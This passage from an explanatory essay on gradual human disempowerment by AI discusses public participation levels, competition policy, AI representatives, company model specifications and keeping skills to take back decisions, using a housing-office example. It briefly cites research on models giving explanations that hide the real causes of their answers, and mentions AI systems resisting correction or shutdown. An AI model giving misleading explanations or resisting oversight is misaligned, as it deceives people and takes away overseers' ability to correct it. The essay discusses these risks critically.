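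At level 4, the drop to forty comments in the fourth year would have triggered a panel instead of giving the director a reason to close the consultation.

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's experiment with a thousand Americans at level 1. The experiment could have reached level 2 if the company had set rules in advance for how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 if it had also promised to adopt the result. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, is at level 4 when it rules on individual posts and at level 1 when it advises on policy.

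A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta, for instance, didn't design the board to represent its users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can legally bind itself, and whether the public trusts the process. Facebook's user votes show the need for this, because they came close to level 4 on paper even though the turnout threshold was almost impossible to meet and the company could abolish the votes.

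An organisation can also move up too soon. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding power can commit everyone to a poor decision if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving the public binding power over one kind of decision at a time, or for a limited period. The housing office could start with a level 2 panel and remove the director's veto after a few years if the panel's rules worked well.

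Recruiting and paying a 50-person panel would cost the housing office only about £5,000 a year if the panel's rules lasted five years. Competition is a harder problem for AI companies, whose shareholders may object to giving power away. Ovadya and colleagues reply that sharing power can harm a company less than the outcomes it otherwise risks, such as a forced break-up, a hurried response to new regulation or a loss of public trust. That gives a company with millions of users some reason to share power, but less reason to one that sells mainly to armies or other companies.

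### Asking the right question, and understanding the answer

Even a binding process gives people little influence if the organisers ask only about minor matters. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify points throughout an AI system's development where people could have a say. The earliest is the decision whether to use AI for the task at all. Later decisions include what data the system learns from, what it should optimise and how it behaves once in use. They accept that most people can't judge technical designs, but people can have views about the properties those designs affect, such as fairness or ease of explanation. Organisations with more expertise could also represent the public.

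Nobody asked the residents whether the housing office should use AI. They could also have had a lot of influence in the first year, when someone decided what the system should count as a theme, and in the second, when an employee gave cost per flat double weight. A binding vote on the colour of the stairwells would score higher on the Democracy Levels than a discussion of those weights, but would give residents less influence over their homes.

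To have a useful say, people also need to understand what the system does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate areas such as law and science on their own. The housing office could publish a page for each estate listing the faults the system counted and the points each one added, so that the tenant could see that her lift had added none.

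A system could meet this requirement with an explanation that sounds sensible but isn't the real reason. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that irrelevant cues could push models towards particular answers, and that the models' explanations rarely mentioned those cues. A better test is whether the explanation predicts what the system does. If the page lists a broken lift as worth ten points, the office can add a broken lift to the estate's data and check whether its score rises by ten. Simple scoring rules pass this test easily, but they may rank estates less accurately than a complex model.

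Making it easier for people to influence institutions may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run, because it would also make the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. If AI systems had already persuaded residents not to care about lifts, a binding panel's decisions would reflect that indifference.

### Spreading control

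Competition policy could prevent a single company from controlling AI decisions in many places. Governments can block mergers, break up dominant companies, and require suppliers to let customers take their data elsewhere. Courts have started to apply competition law to AI. In September 2025 a US judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but barred it from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app.

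In the earlier example, one company could alter the housing systems of four hundred cities overnight. If ten companies each supplied forty cities, a bad change by one of them would do less damage, and a dissatisfied city could switch. But because the cities are the customers, competition would give a director more power over her supplier without giving tenants any more power over the director.

Breaking up companies can also intensify the race to automate. In the two-team model, the team that kept its humans in charge lost because it had a rival. With ten AI companies instead of two, each has more rivals and so more reason to drop any safeguard that slows it down. Competition policy would therefore work best alongside rules that bind every company, although a government may find ten companies harder to supervise than two.

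AI representatives would spread control more widely, to individual people. Kulveit and colleagues hope that these representatives could speak faithfully for people's interests while keeping up with AI-run institutions. In the third year at the housing office, a tenant's representative could read the new list on the day it came out, notice that her lift was missing and write to an official well within the ten working days. The tenant would need only a few minutes to check the letter.

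If every tenant did this, the officials would receive thousands of polished objections and might use AI to answer them. Representatives would help most if they were loyal to their tenants, and if the office limited how much each representative could submit and had to give every objection a substantive answer.

### What AI companies have promised

The constitution that Askell and colleagues wrote for Anthropic's Claude models in January 2026 gives high priority to human oversight. Claude should generally not undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period, even when its other values seem to favour doing so. The stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or harmful values without knowing it. Claude may object or refuse to help, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

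The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Training Claude to refuse, if it works, could preserve some of the protection that people lose when a ruler no longer depends on human soldiers. A ruler might still avoid this obstacle by using a different model. Anthropic also says that the constitution is for its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

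Oversight in this sense mainly means that people can correct the AI, not that the public has a say. When those responsible for Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say by default. The company can also change Claude's constitution, and *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* raises the question of how and when it will do so.

In October 2026, OpenAI made human agency one of five core values in its Model Spec (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America, supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and OpenAI added default behaviours to encourage this. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, noted that OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect the new document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considered the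 new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

These commitments could have made a modest difference at the housing office. A chatbot that supported its user's agency might have helped the tenant decide what she wanted to say about her lift before it drafted her letter. A ranking system that accepted oversight would not have resisted the director switching it off. But neither commitment would have required the director to ask the tenants anything.

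### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

Kulveit and colleagues say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They say that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough, because the economy, culture and the state could still together move away from what people want. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep societies of people and AI systems responsive to human values. The field doesn't yet have a clear picture of what success would look like.

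If nobody knows which arrangement will work, being able to reverse a bad one is especially valuable. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if people began losing influence faster. To restore it, an organisation would need to have kept people with the right expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and a way for people to deliberate together.

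The US Navy had to recover a skill of this kind after it largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Naval Academy was able to learn from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject. If every institution had dropped it, instructors would have had to rebuild the course from books.

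The housing office could maintain two clerks' skills by having them read all the comments each spring and choose three estates without seeing the system's ranking. If the reading took 42 hours and the choice another 38, the exercise would use 80 hours a year, or about a twentieth of one full-time job. Any estate that the clerks chose but the system ranked low would deserve a second look. The contract with the system's supplier should let the office keep its data and return to the old procedure without a penalty.

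A company with rivals would find such an exercise harder to justify, since it would be paying for staff it may never need. Regulators could require the exercise of every company that runs an essential service, much as they require all banks to hold capital against losses that may never happen. Companies could still evade the rule by choosing an easy week or letting staff prepare, so the regulator should choose the date.

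These exercises also have to start early. In the first year, the housing office still employed people who had read residents' comments for years, and residents still sent in about 6,000 comments. By the fourth year, the office would have to recruit and train new clerks, who would have only forty comments to practise on.
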